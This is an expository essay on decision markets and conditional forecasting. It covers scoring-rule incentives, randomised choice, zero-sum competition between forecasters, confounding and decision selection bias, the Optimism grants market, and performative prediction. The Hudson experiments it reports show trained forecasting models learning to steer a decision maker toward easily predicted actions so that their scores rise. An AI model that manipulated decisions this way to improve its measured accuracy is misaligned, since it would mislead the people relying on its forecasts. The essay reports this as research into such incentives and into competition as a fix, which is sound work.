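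This model avoids the earlier problem because the mayor's decision doesn't affect whether it rains, so the mayor can score the forecast either way. A firm that hopes to build the flood barrier presents both difficulties, because it wants the contract and because the agency, if it builds the barrier, will never observe how the wetland would have done. Compensating the firm for losing the contract would remove its direct interest in the barrier, but not any incentive its accuracy payments gave it to steer the agency's choice.

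### Why a market does not remove the problem

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which rely on many forecasters instead of one. The decision maker opens a market for each option, treats its price as a forecast of what would happen if that option were chosen, takes the option with the best price and refunds the bets on the others. In the version that theorists usually analyse, traders revise the forecasts in turn, and each earns the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast they replaced.

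Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how a trader can exploit such a market. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader corrects the solar forecast and leaves wind alone, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they didn't change the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the trader expects to earn 0.11 on the Brier score. (Chen and colleagues use a version of the score that doubles this.) The company then has a one-third chance of profit instead of two-fifths.

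Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule, which keeps a single forecaster honest, does no better here. Suppose a trader replaces a forecast of r with the true chance, q. They expect to earn q² for their own forecast, minus the 2qr − r² that their predecessor's forecast would have earned, which leaves

q² − 2qr + r² = (q − r)².

The stake in success has cancelled out, leaving only the size of the correction, which is again 0.11 for solar and zero for wind.

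Markets can therefore distort the choice differently from a lone forecaster. A lone forecaster paid for accuracy gains by steering the decision towards options that are easy to predict, whereas a trader gains by steering it towards options the market has misjudged, which may well be the ones other traders know least about. Othman and Sandholm proved that under the max rule, whatever scoring rule the market uses, there are situations in which a trader gains by exaggerating the prospects of a worse option.

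Selling shares to several experts at once can restore honesty, but it loses some advantages of ordinary prediction markets. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, unless the others' information already settles the decision, no expert may profit from the project's failure. That rules out short-selling, the normal way to bet that a price is too high. The decision maker also cannot pay experts according to how far they moved the forecast. An expert whose information turns out to change nothing still expects to earn money, while someone who agrees with the price in an ordinary prediction market expects to earn nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest giving more shares to experts whose information looks more valuable, which requires the decision maker to judge the experts before hearing from them.

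Brown and McCormick (2026) write in *Carroll Mechanisms* that it is still hard to use market-like mechanisms to make real decisions. They built a market in linked propositions to help groups reason together, but report that the framework does not yet produce decisions in a principled way.

### Choosing at random, now and then

Chen and colleagues keep the market but have the decision maker draw the option at random after it closes. The favourite's probability can be as close to 100% as the decision maker likes, but every option must have some chance. The decision maker then divides the traders' scores by the probability of the option drawn, so forecasts about an option with a one-in-ten chance count ten times as much if that option is drawn.

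The two adjustments cancel, so each trader expects to earn what they would in separate markets that all paid out. Suppose the energy company chooses the favourite with probability 90% and the other option with probability 10%. The trader who knows the truth about solar now expects to earn 0.11 by correcting the solar forecast, whichever option is the favourite. Falsely claiming that wind has no chance lowers the trader's expected earnings by 0.16, more than the correction earns, because the company may still build wind turbines and reveal the error.

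Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question from each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the mark it receives by that chance.

A decision market needs this randomness to be strictly proper in this sense. If two traders' beliefs differ only about an option that the decision maker will certainly not choose, both traders expect the same payoff from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, and it can't be honest for both. There are exceptions with a single expert, but Chen and colleagues show that they are too rare to be much use.

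This solution requires the decision maker to sometimes take an option they know to be worse, possibly the worst available. If the flood agency valued the wetland at £15.8 million and the barrier at £7.6 million, a 1% chance of building the barrier anyway would cost it £82,000 on average. A smaller chance would reduce that cost but make the payments more extreme. Suppose the agency normally fined forecasters £1,000 times the squared error. A forecaster who gave the barrier a 4% chance of failing would then owe £922 if it was built and failed. With a 1% chance of selection, the fine would be £92,160, and with a 0.1% chance it would be £921,600. Few forecasters could pay that, and few would be indifferent to the risk, although the theory assumes they are.

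Traders must also believe that the agency would spend public money on the inferior programme if a random draw selected it. Hudson doubts that people can commit to this when the option is bad enough. Hudson also points out that in machine learning, where the forecaster is a model in training, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

Even with the right randomisation, a market makes honesty the best strategy only for traders who consider one trade at a time. Chen and colleagues note that a trader who can trade again may gain by first misleading others and later correcting them. They show that forward-looking traders eventually reveal everything they know if information about each option is independent of information about the others, but they leave the general case open.

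*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to run the randomised market by trading securities, which is how most people expect a market to work. Average earnings are the same as under the scoring formula, but the spread of actual payouts may differ.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding the random draw altogether by paying experts to predict something observable that stands in for each option's consequences. The scores then don't depend on the choice, so the decision maker can always take the favourite. The flood agency might build scale models of both programmes, pay for forecasts of how each performs in a test tank, and choose freely. The forecasts would be honest, but the agency would still have to decide how far the tank results apply to the valley.

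### A decision market for replications

Random selection has the smallest downside when no option is very harmful, as is roughly the case when scientists choose which published experiments to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues ran a decision market to make this choice among 41 social science experiments that *PNAS* had published between 2015 and 2018. All 41 had been conducted on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For two weeks in November 2021, 162 researchers traded on whether each finding would replicate, meaning that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Each trader started with 100 tokens, worth $50 in total.

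The traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the other 17. A winning share paid one token if its study was among the 24 at the extremes. It paid 8.5 tokens if its study was one of the random pair, because each of the 17 had a 2-in-17 chance of selection. The team cancelled all holdings in the 15 studies that were not selected. Without the random pair, traders would have had reason to bet only on studies they expected to finish near the top or bottom.

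| Group | Average forecast replication rate | Actual replications |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 86.6% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 12 lowest prices | 29.6% | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 2 chosen at random | – | 0 of 2 |
| All 26 | 58.5% | 14 of 26 (54%) |

The prices therefore separated stronger findings from weaker ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.505 between price and outcome. Holzmeister and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since it missed the strict statistical threshold they had set in advance, and 26 studies is a small sample. The repeats averaged 1,018 participants, against 292 in the original studies, so probably few of them failed for lack of participants.

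An unpaid survey did about as well as the market. The same researchers had filled it in before trading, estimating each study's chances, and their average answers had a correlation of 0.476 with the outcomes. The market had a slightly lower Brier score, which measures squared error (0.188, compared with 0.202 for the survey), but the difference could easily have been chance. Holzmeister and colleagues accept that a simple poll may be the more practical tool. Forecasters in an unpaid poll also have no score to improve by steering the decision, although they have less reason to think hard.

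The project shows that researchers can run a randomised decision market and get useful prices from it. It doesn't show whether the random pair kept forecasters honest, because the team ran no comparison market without a random pair. The stakes were also small. Repeating a study that the market had not singled out harmed nobody and told the team something about whether it replicates. A flood agency would find it much harder to justify building the wrong programme to keep forecasts honest.

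### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution doesn't require the decision maker to choose at random or give forecasters a share in the result. The decision maker asks at least two forecasters about every option and pays each of them their own score on the chosen option minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. If the decision maker takes an option that is easy to predict, everyone's score rises by the same amount and nobody gains, so forecasters who know the same things have no reason to steer the decision toward such options.

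The decision maker also needs a way to combine reports that disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision maker is optimistic, meaning they believe the most favourable forecast for each option and then take the option that looks best. By this theorem, if there are two or more forecasters and they all know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best option and every forecaster tells the truth about it. An equilibrium here is a set of reports where no forecaster could gain by changing only their own.

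Othman and Sandholm's example shows how the proof works. Suppose both forecasters say that the 50% option has only a 20% chance, so the decision maker takes the 25% option. Both earn zero. If either switches to the truth, the optimistic decision maker believes the 50% forecast and takes that option, and the honest forecaster beats the other by 0.097 on the logarithmic score, so each has a reason to break the agreement to lie.

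Suppose instead that both forecasters report 60% for the 25% option. Here too, a forecaster can gain by telling the truth. If either one switches to an honest 25%, the decision stays the same because the decision maker still believes the other's 60%, and the honest forecaster expects to win by 0.11.

A decision maker with two forecasters does not have to be optimistic. They can average the reports if their own preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition of expected utility theory, or they can pick one forecaster at random and follow that person's best forecast. The forecasters do have to compete, because Hudson proves that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum. An AI developer who wanted honest conditional forecasts therefore could not count on getting the right incentives by accident.

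Forecasts for options that aren't taken remain less reliable, since nobody tests them. Competition discourages only the worst lies about these options, because a rival might expose a large enough error by getting the decision maker to take the option. A decision maker who wants more reliable forecasts can randomise, as Chen and colleagues recommend, but only among options they would be willing to take if they knew the truth, so they never have to risk a catastrophic one.

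The options also need enough detail. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about the dishes. If a forecaster predicts that the professor won't enjoy a restaurant, the professor may order something cheap there and make the prediction come true. Listing every dish at every restaurant as a separate option solves this but makes the list very long. Hudson shows that the decision maker can search the list by repeatedly asking which half contains the better choice, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand options.

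Hudson tested the idea on small simulated decision problems, each with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences chose among the actions, usually favouring those with better forecasts. Hudson then trained models to predict the outcomes. The training accounted for how each prediction affected the decision, so that the models could learn to influence the choice.

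Without competition, the models did learn it. Their accuracy on the chosen action became the highest of any group, while their accuracy across all eight actions first improved and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about that point. Errors were self-reinforcing, because once a model had a poor forecast for some action, keeping the decision maker away from that action was easier than correcting the forecast.

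Hudson tried two forms of competition. In one, a model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical predictions. In the other, dropout, which makes random changes inside the model, produced two different predictions that competed. Under both, accuracy improved on the chosen action and across all eight actions, and the decision maker's results kept rising after results with the other models had levelled off.

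A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two different predictions removed this behavior faster and more completely than taking away the models' influence over the decision during training. Hudson suspects this was because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions. The results barely changed when the Brier score replaced the logarithmic score, when averaging replaced optimism, or when there were more than two predictions.

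These experiments are good evidence that the incentives work as the theorem implies when a model responds to them, but weaker evidence about real forecasters, because Hudson designed the training to include an opportunity to steer and the environment had only eight actions.

The assumption that all forecasters know the same things is harder to satisfy, and without it forecasters can face the same temptation as the trader in a decision market. Suppose one forecaster honestly believes that solar power has a 60% chance of profit and wind 50%, while a better-informed one knows that solar's chance is only 30% and agrees about wind. The decision maker averages their forecasts. If both are honest, solar averages 45% and wind 50%, so the company chooses wind and neither forecaster outscores the other. But if the better-informed forecaster says 30% for wind as well, wind's average drops to 40%. The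 company then chooses solar, the worse option, and the better-informed forecaster beats their rival by 0.09 on the Brier score because the rival overestimated solar's chance.

Hudson acknowledges the gap and thinks it matters less when both forecasters are parts of the same AI model. The dropout experiments give some support to that view, since honesty improved even though the two predictions differed. But two noisy versions of a model trained on the same data disagree mostly by chance, whereas decision makers usually consult several human experts because each knows something the others do not.

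## Separating what an option causes from what its selection reveals

Even an honest forecaster can mislead the flood agency by reporting the failure rate among valleys that chose to build a barrier. The agency wants to know what a barrier would do in its own valley, and it may not be able to infer that from this rate.

### Conditional and causal probabilities

Let Y be an outcome and *a* an option. The conditional probability, P(Y | a), is how often Y happens when people choose *a*. The causal probability, P(Y | do(a)), is how often Y would happen if somebody imposed *a*, regardless of what people would otherwise have chosen. The causal effect of one option instead of another is the difference between their causal probabilities. Conditional and causal probabilities can differ when there is a confounder, something that influences both the choice and the outcome.

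*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a hypothetical numerical example. Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush are competing for the US presidency, and voters want to know whether their choice affects the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. The world is equally likely to be in any of seven states. Kim Jong-un stays in power in four of them, and rebels overthrow him in the other three.

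| | States in which Clinton wins | States in which Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power and attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Kim stays in power and does not attack | 1 | 1 |
| Rebels overthrow Kim, so there is no attack | 1 | 2 |

An attack happens in one of the three states where Clinton wins and one of the four where Bush wins, so the probability of an attack is 33% given a Clinton win and 25% given a Bush win. But the example assumes that changing the winner would not change whether an attack happens in any of the seven states. Installing either candidate would therefore leave the risk at two in seven, or 29%, so voting for Bush would not make an attack less likely.

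Anyone who knows the confounder can correct for it. If C is the confounder, the formula is

P(Y | do(a)) = Σ P(Y | a, C = c) P(C = c),

where the sum runs over the values that C can take. The risk of attack is one-half if Kim stays in power and zero if he falls, whoever wins the election. He stays in power in four states out of seven, which gives two in seven again. The difficulty is that forecasters would have to agree on a list of confounders and then make a forecast for every combination of them. Ten yes-or-no confounders and two candidates would require 2,048 forecasts.

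Real markets raise the same doubt. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) looked at a market, run for internet points, on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The prices implied an 18% chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it did not. One explanation for the gap is that a no-fly zone might well lead to clashes that escalate. Another is that declaring one would reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and so more likely to do other dangerous things. Dynomight thought the first explanation was probably right, but nobody could confirm that from the prices.

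### How refunds raise prices

A decision market produces conditional probabilities because of the way it pays. A share in option *a* pays $1 if the decision maker takes *a* and Y happens, nothing if the decision maker takes *a* and Y does not happen, and the usual refund if the decision maker takes another option. Someone who pays x for a share therefore expects a profit of

P(a) × [P(Y | a) − x].

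The expected profit is zero when x equals P(Y | a). The chance that the decision maker takes *a* affects the size of the expected profit but not the break-even price.

The trouble starts when the decision depends on how good the option is. Scott Alexander, another blogger, had suggested letting people bet on whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read the commenter's written appeal. Dynomight imagines that an assistant reads the appeals first and passes on only those with at least an 80% chance of success. Any share that costs less than 80 cents is a good buy, even if the appeal is hopeless, because a hopeless appeal will never reach Alexander and the buyer will get a refund. A trader who thought an appeal had a 10% chance and bid 10 cents would be outbid by someone who understood the refunds.

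Replacing the assistant with the market price does not solve this. Suppose Alexander reads only the appeals whose price ends above 25 cents. A trader who thinks an appeal priced at 30 cents has a true chance of 20% would like to bet against it. If the trader is right, others will probably come to agree, the price will fall below 25 cents and the market will cancel the bet. If the trader is wrong, the price will probably stay up and the bet will stand. Sceptics therefore have little reason to trade, and the price stays too high.

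### Two coins

Dynomight later reduced the problem to two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has its own market. When trading ends, somebody flips the coin whose shares have the higher price and, if it lands heads, pays $1 for each of those shares. Holders of shares in the other coin get their money back. Anyone who wants heads and has to choose without learning more should choose A.

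Traders will nevertheless pay more for B if they expect to find out which kind of coin it is before trading ends. Suppose a trader pays x for a share in B. There is a 59% chance that B always lands heads, in which case its price will rise, somebody will flip it and the trader will receive $1. There is a 41% chance that it always lands tails. If so, the trader gets a refund of x with probability q, because the news comes out in time and the market switches to A, and otherwise loses everything. The trader breaks even when

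x = 0.59 + 0.41qx,

which gives

x = 0.59/(1 − 0.41q).

| Chance of a refund if B always lands tails (q) | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.59 |
| 4.1% | $0.60 |
| 50% | $0.74 |
| 84% | $0.90 |
| 100% | $1.00 |

A refund chance of just over 4% is enough to raise B's price above A's. A's price stays at 60 cents because nobody has anything more to learn about A.

In 2025 Bolton Bailey tried this on Manifold, a website where people bet with play money. Hanson sets out the rules in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Bailey promised to reveal, 24 hours before trading ended, whether B was bad. The traders all knew that A was more likely to land heads, yet B's price reached 90 cents. That is the break-even price for someone who thinks that, if B is bad, there is an 84% chance of a refund. Bailey revealed the answer before the decision, so the final prices were accurate and the early mispricing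 did not lead to a bad choice.

The bias here favours the option that people expect to learn more about. The buyer of a share in B keeps the gain after good news and gets a refund after bad news, so the share is worth more when more news is still to come. A forecaster paid for accuracy has the opposite bias and prefers options with predictable results.

Dynomight also designed a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day there is a one-in-thirty chance that trading ends at once and a one-in-thirty chance that somebody reveals B's nature. The two events are equally likely to come first, so q is 50% and B costs 74 cents. Half the time, somebody flips B while its nature is still unknown. With these coins, the mistake lowers the chance of heads only from 60% to 59%, but the loss could easily be larger. If B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, its break-even price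 would still be 62 cents, and the market would choose it over a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

### Price, information, decision

Hanson, who coined the word "futarchy" for governing by decision markets, calls this bias decision selection bias and listed it among the potential problems in the slides for an early talk, *Conditional Markets*. He agrees that both coin cases produce badly biased prices, but points out that in both, traders set the price, then information comes out, and then somebody uses it to decide. If no relevant information comes out between the price and the decision, the decision reveals nothing that the price did not already reflect, and the bias disappears.

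Sometimes the decision maker already has the information that the forecasters lack. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* describes a board that knows more than the traders about whether to dismiss its chief executive. In a simple version, the company is equally likely to be in good or bad shape. If it is in bad shape, its shares will be worth $50 under a new chief executive and $30 under the present one. If it is in good shape, they will be worth $90 under a new one and $100 under the present one. The board knows which is true, so it dismisses the chief executive only when the company is in bad shape.

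Shares conditional on dismissal will therefore trade at $50, and shares conditional on keeping the chief executive will trade at $100. An outside shareholder who took these prices as advice would want to keep the chief executive. But dismissal is better given what the traders know, with an average of $70 against $65. The $50 gap mostly reflects the company's health.

*Decision Selection Bias* presents this kind of reversal as a worst case and concludes that the problem is rare overall. It supports this conclusion with diagrams of other possible correlations between the two share values, most of which do not reverse the advice. The diagrams help show what a reversal requires, but they are not a sample of real decisions, and boards generally know things that traders don't.

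Hanson's remedies all try to get the information into the price before the decision. The board can let the market decide, publish what it knows, or allow people with inside knowledge to trade. It should announce when it will decide, measure prices over a short period just beforehand, and pay more for information as that time approaches so that traders do not hold it back. If it does not know when it will want to decide, it can hold a new market before each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

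The "wait" option works well for the coins. Just before a possible flip, with no news due, B is worth 59 cents and A is worth 60. If waiting were certain to reveal whether B always lands heads, someone who waited could flip B if it does and A if it doesn't, and would get heads 84% of the time. B's inflated price partly reflected this value of waiting. With a separate market for waiting, B's price no longer has to include that value.

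Announcing the timing helps less when the decision-maker's motives are hidden. Dynomight imagines a billionaire who has bought a company and is rumoured to hate its chief executive enough to dismiss him and then ruin the firm out of spite. The chief executive is so bad that replacing him would help the company. But if he is dismissed, traders will suspect that the rumours are true and expect the share price to fall. The billionaire could correct the prices by trading on their true intentions, but a billionaire who does plan to ruin the company has little reason to reveal it.

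Some readers of the two-coin argument offered a different defence, accepting that traders may overpay for an option that is likely to lose but arguing that the incentive fades once a bid would make that option win. If B costs 55 cents and trading is about to end, a buyer risks nothing, because the market will choose A and refund the money. But a buyer who pushes B above A's 60 cents will own shares worth 59 cents and get no refund, because B will be flipped. So nobody should make B the favourite unless they believe it is the better coin. On this view, the prices of rejected options may be wrong, but the market still chooses correctly.

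Dynomight replied that traders know different things. Someone who bids B up a week before the end can rely on others to bid it down if B is bad, so if B is still on top at the end, that is evidence in its favour. Dynomight accepted that the last bidder has a reason to be honest, but worried that people would then wait until the last moment to trade.

The defence is right about the last moment of trading if everyone knows when that is, but it fails when trading may end at any time. In the version with the 45% coin, someone who pays 61 cents for B knows that somebody may flip it that evening at a loss, but the chance of news and a refund makes up for the risk. The defence therefore depends on following Hanson's advice to fix and announce the moment of decision, which a government may be unable to do if events force it to decide.

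### The bronze bull

A harsher criticism is that a market can create its own confounder even when it fully controls the decision. For example, someone might propose spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. Traders all agree that the bull would be a waste of money, but they also believe that the market approves such luxuries only when the economy is strong. They therefore value shares in national welfare with the bull more highly than shares in national welfare without it, so the market approves the bull.

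Suppose that welfare is 100 in a strong economy and 50 in a weak one, that each is equally likely, and that the bull lowers welfare by 1. Suppose also that the market approves the bull 70% of the time when the economy is strong and 30% of the time when it is weak. Then expected welfare is

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 − 1 = 84

given approval, and

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65

given rejection. Approval looks 19 points better although it makes everyone 1 point worse off. The same reasoning could make a market reject a useful economic stimulus, because approving one would suggest that a crisis was coming. Economists call a self-fulfilling belief of this kind a sunspot equilibrium, since the thing people coordinate on need have no more connection with the economy than sunspots do.

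On this argument, a little randomness would not help much. If the government ignored the market and decided by coin toss in 5% of cases, the bull's apparent advantage would shrink from 19 points to 18. The government would have to toss a coin more than 95% of the time for the bull's apparent advantage to become a disadvantage.

However, the calculation relies on the disputed assumption that approval reveals something about the economy that traders cannot otherwise see. Suppose traders share the same information and know that the odds are even. The economy alone is worth 75, so welfare is 74 with the bull and 75 without it. If superstition keeps the price of rejection shares at 65, a trader with enough money can buy them until they cost slightly more than 74. The market then rejects the bull, the bets on rejection stand, and the trader has paid less than 75 for shares worth 75. A superstition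 can survive only if no trader has both the money and the confidence to do this.

The argument is more convincing when each trader knows a little about the economy and nobody knows what the others know. Trading then brings out information right up to the decision, and an early buyer has to consider what approval would reveal about the economy. As in Hanson's sequence, information arrives between the early trade and the decision, but here it comes from the traders, so even a well-behaved government cannot prevent the problem by keeping quiet. A quiet period before the decision would reduce the problem if traders had already revealed most of what they knew. The bronze bull is still hypothetical, and the approval rates of 70% and 30% are assumptions that nobody has derived from how traders behave.

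The pessimistic figures for randomness also depend on which bets pay out. Tossing a coin in 5% of cases achieves little if the bets in the other 95% count equally. If only the bets in the random cases count, the price has to reflect what the option causes, because nothing about the economy affects the coin toss. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the decision maker chooses at random and the bets stand. Otherwise, the market cancels the bets and the decision maker can follow the prices. The same idea underlies the weighted scores that keep traders honest about options the decision maker rarely takes.

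*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes an extreme version of this, in which bets stand only 0.1% of the time. (EDT, or evidential decision theory, judges an act by how good the news of it would be, and so uses conditional probabilities.) Critics answer that such a market would be cheap to manipulate. Suppose two firms want a contract, the government follows the market's advice 80% of the time, and bets stand in 1% of cases, split evenly between the firms. A firm could then stake 158 times the contract's value on raising its own market price and still expect to profit, even if it lost the whole stake whenever the bets stood.

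That calculation leaves out the other traders, who have an incentive to bet against the firm. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes raising all the stakes in proportion, so that correcting a price is as profitable on average as in an ordinary market. A sponsor offering traders a $10 million subsidy with a 0.1% chance of being paid out could insure against that risk for slightly more than $10,000. One commenter objected that traders would still have to tie up large sums that could be earning 5% elsewhere. The lost interest would be small for a week-long bet but substantial for a bet on the effects of a ten-year policy.

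Hanson prefers a less harmful kind of randomization. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests that a government randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept, because failing to adopt a good policy usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. This gives a sound estimate of what would happen without each proposal if, as a reader pointed out, the bets are conditional on random rejection rather than on rejection in general. The estimate of what would happen with the proposal could still be biased.

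### A market for grants

In 2025 Optimism, an organisation behind a family of linked blockchain networks, compared a decision market with its own committee, the Grants Council. The market and the council each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and each chosen project received 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The grants were meant to increase the value of the assets deposited on Optimism's networks. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters took part, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The forecasters bet play money on how much each project's deposits would grow between 20 March and 12 June if it received a grant.

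Two projects made both lists, leaving three on each side to compare. Deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. One project, Balancer & Beets, accounted for most of the difference. The council had ranked it sixth, one point behind fifth place, so one council member changing their mind could have removed most of the market's lead.

The forecasts for the market's five choices added up to $239 million, about $200 million more than the actual growth, which one reader put at about $31 million. Rocket Pool had the highest forecast, $59 million, but ended with no deposits by the official measure, apparently because people had misunderstood what that measure counted. The market chose the two projects that grew most and the one that did worst, while the council's choices were closer to the middle.

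Optimism suggests that the forecasts were high because nobody lost real money by being wrong, because people could bid a project up to win it a grant, and because the amount of play money the organisers put into each market may have set a misleading starting point. If the site cancelled bets on unfunded projects, as decision markets normally do, refunds would also have raised prices. Even without any of this, picking the top five of 22 noisy forecasts would lead to disappointment, which is known as the optimizer's curse. One experiment can't separate these causes. If the errors were similar for every project, they may not have harmed the choice much.

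The refund bias favours uncertain options, so it could explain the greater variation, but three projects on each side are too few to tell. They are also too few to show that the market chose better than the council. Optimism concludes that the market did at least as well, and notes that six projects appeared in both top tens. But two lists of ten drawn at random from 22 projects would share four or five on average, so an overlap of six is weak evidence that the two methods agreed.

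The comparison was also less fair than it looks. A council member complained that the council had received little more than names on a spreadsheet, had no coherent way of choosing, and had left some voting slots blank. The organisers replied that the council had been free to request its usual applications. The member suggested comparing the market with a random selection next time, which would at least test whether the market did better than chance. The experiment establishes only that a few hundred people, most of them new to Optimism's affairs, could produce a usable ranking using play money, and that their growth figures were worthless as forecasts.

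### Choosing by level instead of change

Optimism's forecasters estimated how much each project would grow if it received a grant, including growth that would have happened without one. A second report, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, tried to measure the effect of the grants by comparing projects just above and just below the cut-off. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth received a grant. Deposits seemed to grow more in the funded projects. After the analysts adjusted for how each project had been growing since December, the difference was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The sample of 5 funded and 17 unfunded projects was too small to rule out a real effect.

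The flood agency does not have this problem when it compares two programmes for one valley. The valley's risk without either programme is the same in both comparisons, so the programme with the lower risk of failure also reduces the risk more. A grant-maker choosing among 22 projects, or a doctor choosing among patients, has a different starting point for each, so ranking them by predicted outcome does not separate where each one started from what the help would do.

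*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) measures how much this can matter, using an experiment at the City University of New York. The university reminds many students on federal financial aid to renew their applications. In 2017, researchers sent extra texts and emails to a randomly chosen half of 25,167 community-college students who had not yet renewed. The messages raised the share who filed by the June deadline from 37% to 43%.

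Athey and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the university could have sent the extra messages to only half of the students. A common rule is to choose the people most at risk, here the students least likely to file. Another is to estimate the effect of the messages on each student and choose those with the largest effects. Because the original experiment assigned the messages at random, the researchers could estimate the result of any such rule from the students who happened to receive the treatment it would have given them. They tested each rule on students whose data they had not used to build it.

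| Which half gets the messages | Share filing by the deadline | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | 0% |
| Students least likely to file | about 38.5% | under a third |
| A random half | about 40% | half |
| Largest effects, estimated by a causal forest | 41.2% | 68% |
| Largest effects, estimated by a simpler model | about 42% | about 75% |

(The full benefit is what the university would have gained by sending the messages to everyone. The filing rates for the random half and the simpler model follow from the other figures.)

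Sending messages to the students most at risk of not filing worked worse than sending them to students chosen at random. The predictions did identify students who were unlikely to file, but many of those students were unlikely to file whatever anyone sent them, and some had already dropped out. The messages worked best on students who were already fairly close to filing.

The simpler model shows why. It assumes that the messages multiply every student's odds of filing by the same amount. If they raise the odds by 35%, for example, a student's chance of filing rises from 5% to 6.6%, from 50% to 57%, or from 95% to 96%. The effect is largest for students with a middling chance of filing, and a ranking by predicted outcome places those students in the middle of the list.

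Reversing the ranking, so that the students most likely to file came first, worked quite well. When the university could reach a large share of students, this beat the causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates each student's response from similar students. But the researchers learned this only from the experiment. Beforehand, it was just as plausible that the messages would help the students most at risk, and a stronger intervention than a text message might have done so. Athey and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ascarza that found the same mistake in marketing, where a programme to retain customers did considerably worse when it targeted those most likely to leave than when it targeted those it was most likely to persuade to stay.

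Using the right criterion does not guarantee the best choice either, because effects are harder to estimate than outcomes. Researchers can see whether a student who received the messages filed, but not whether that student would have filed without them. The causal forest estimated the right quantity, but its estimates were noisy. The simpler model did better by combining an accurate prediction of who would file unprompted with a rough assumption about how the messages worked. In simulations, Athey and colleagues found that the simpler model kept this advantage only when students' responses to the messages were fairly similar, and that the causal forest did better when responses varied a great deal.

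## Handling forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change an outcome even when nobody uses it to choose among options. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is about. In one of the paper's examples, a lender predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

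Some forecasts help prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted and give those patients extra care. If the care works, fewer of them return and their predicted risk looks too high.

### Correct reports and high-scoring reports

Suppose a newspaper publishes p, its forecast probability that a bank will fail this month, and that the bank then fails with probability

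f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

A report is self-consistent if it equals the probability it produces. Here that means p = 0.1 + 0.8p, and the only solution is 50%.

The report that scores best is a different one. Counting the Brier score as a loss, so that lower is better, the forecaster expects to lose

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p).

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Average Brier loss |
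|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only correct report earns the worst score. A forecaster who wants a good score will publish 0% or 100%, because either report makes the outcome much easier to predict, even though both are wrong by ten percentage points. The forecaster has no preference between the two, although one probably saves the bank and the other probably destroys it.

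The logarithmic score doesn't solve the problem. It rules out reports of exactly 0% and 100%, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite. But the best-scoring reports are still too extreme: about 4% when the true chance is about 13%, and about 96% when it is about 87%.

A forecaster with less influence misreports by less. If the bank fails with probability 0.2 + 0.2p, the self-consistent report is 25%, but the Brier score is best at about 17%, which produces a true chance of about 23%. In general, let α be the change in the true probability for each unit change in the report. Unless the best-scoring report is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

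p − f(p) = α(p − ½).

The forecaster therefore exaggerates in whichever direction leads away from even odds, and exaggerates more when the forecast has more influence.

A correct report is not necessarily the best one for depositors. In the first example, the bank fails half the time if the newspaper publishes 50%, but only 10% of the time if it publishes a false 0%, so a regulator might well prefer the false report. But the formula holds only if depositors keep believing the newspaper, and they probably wouldn't if it published 0% every month and one bank in ten failed.

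### What the theory shows

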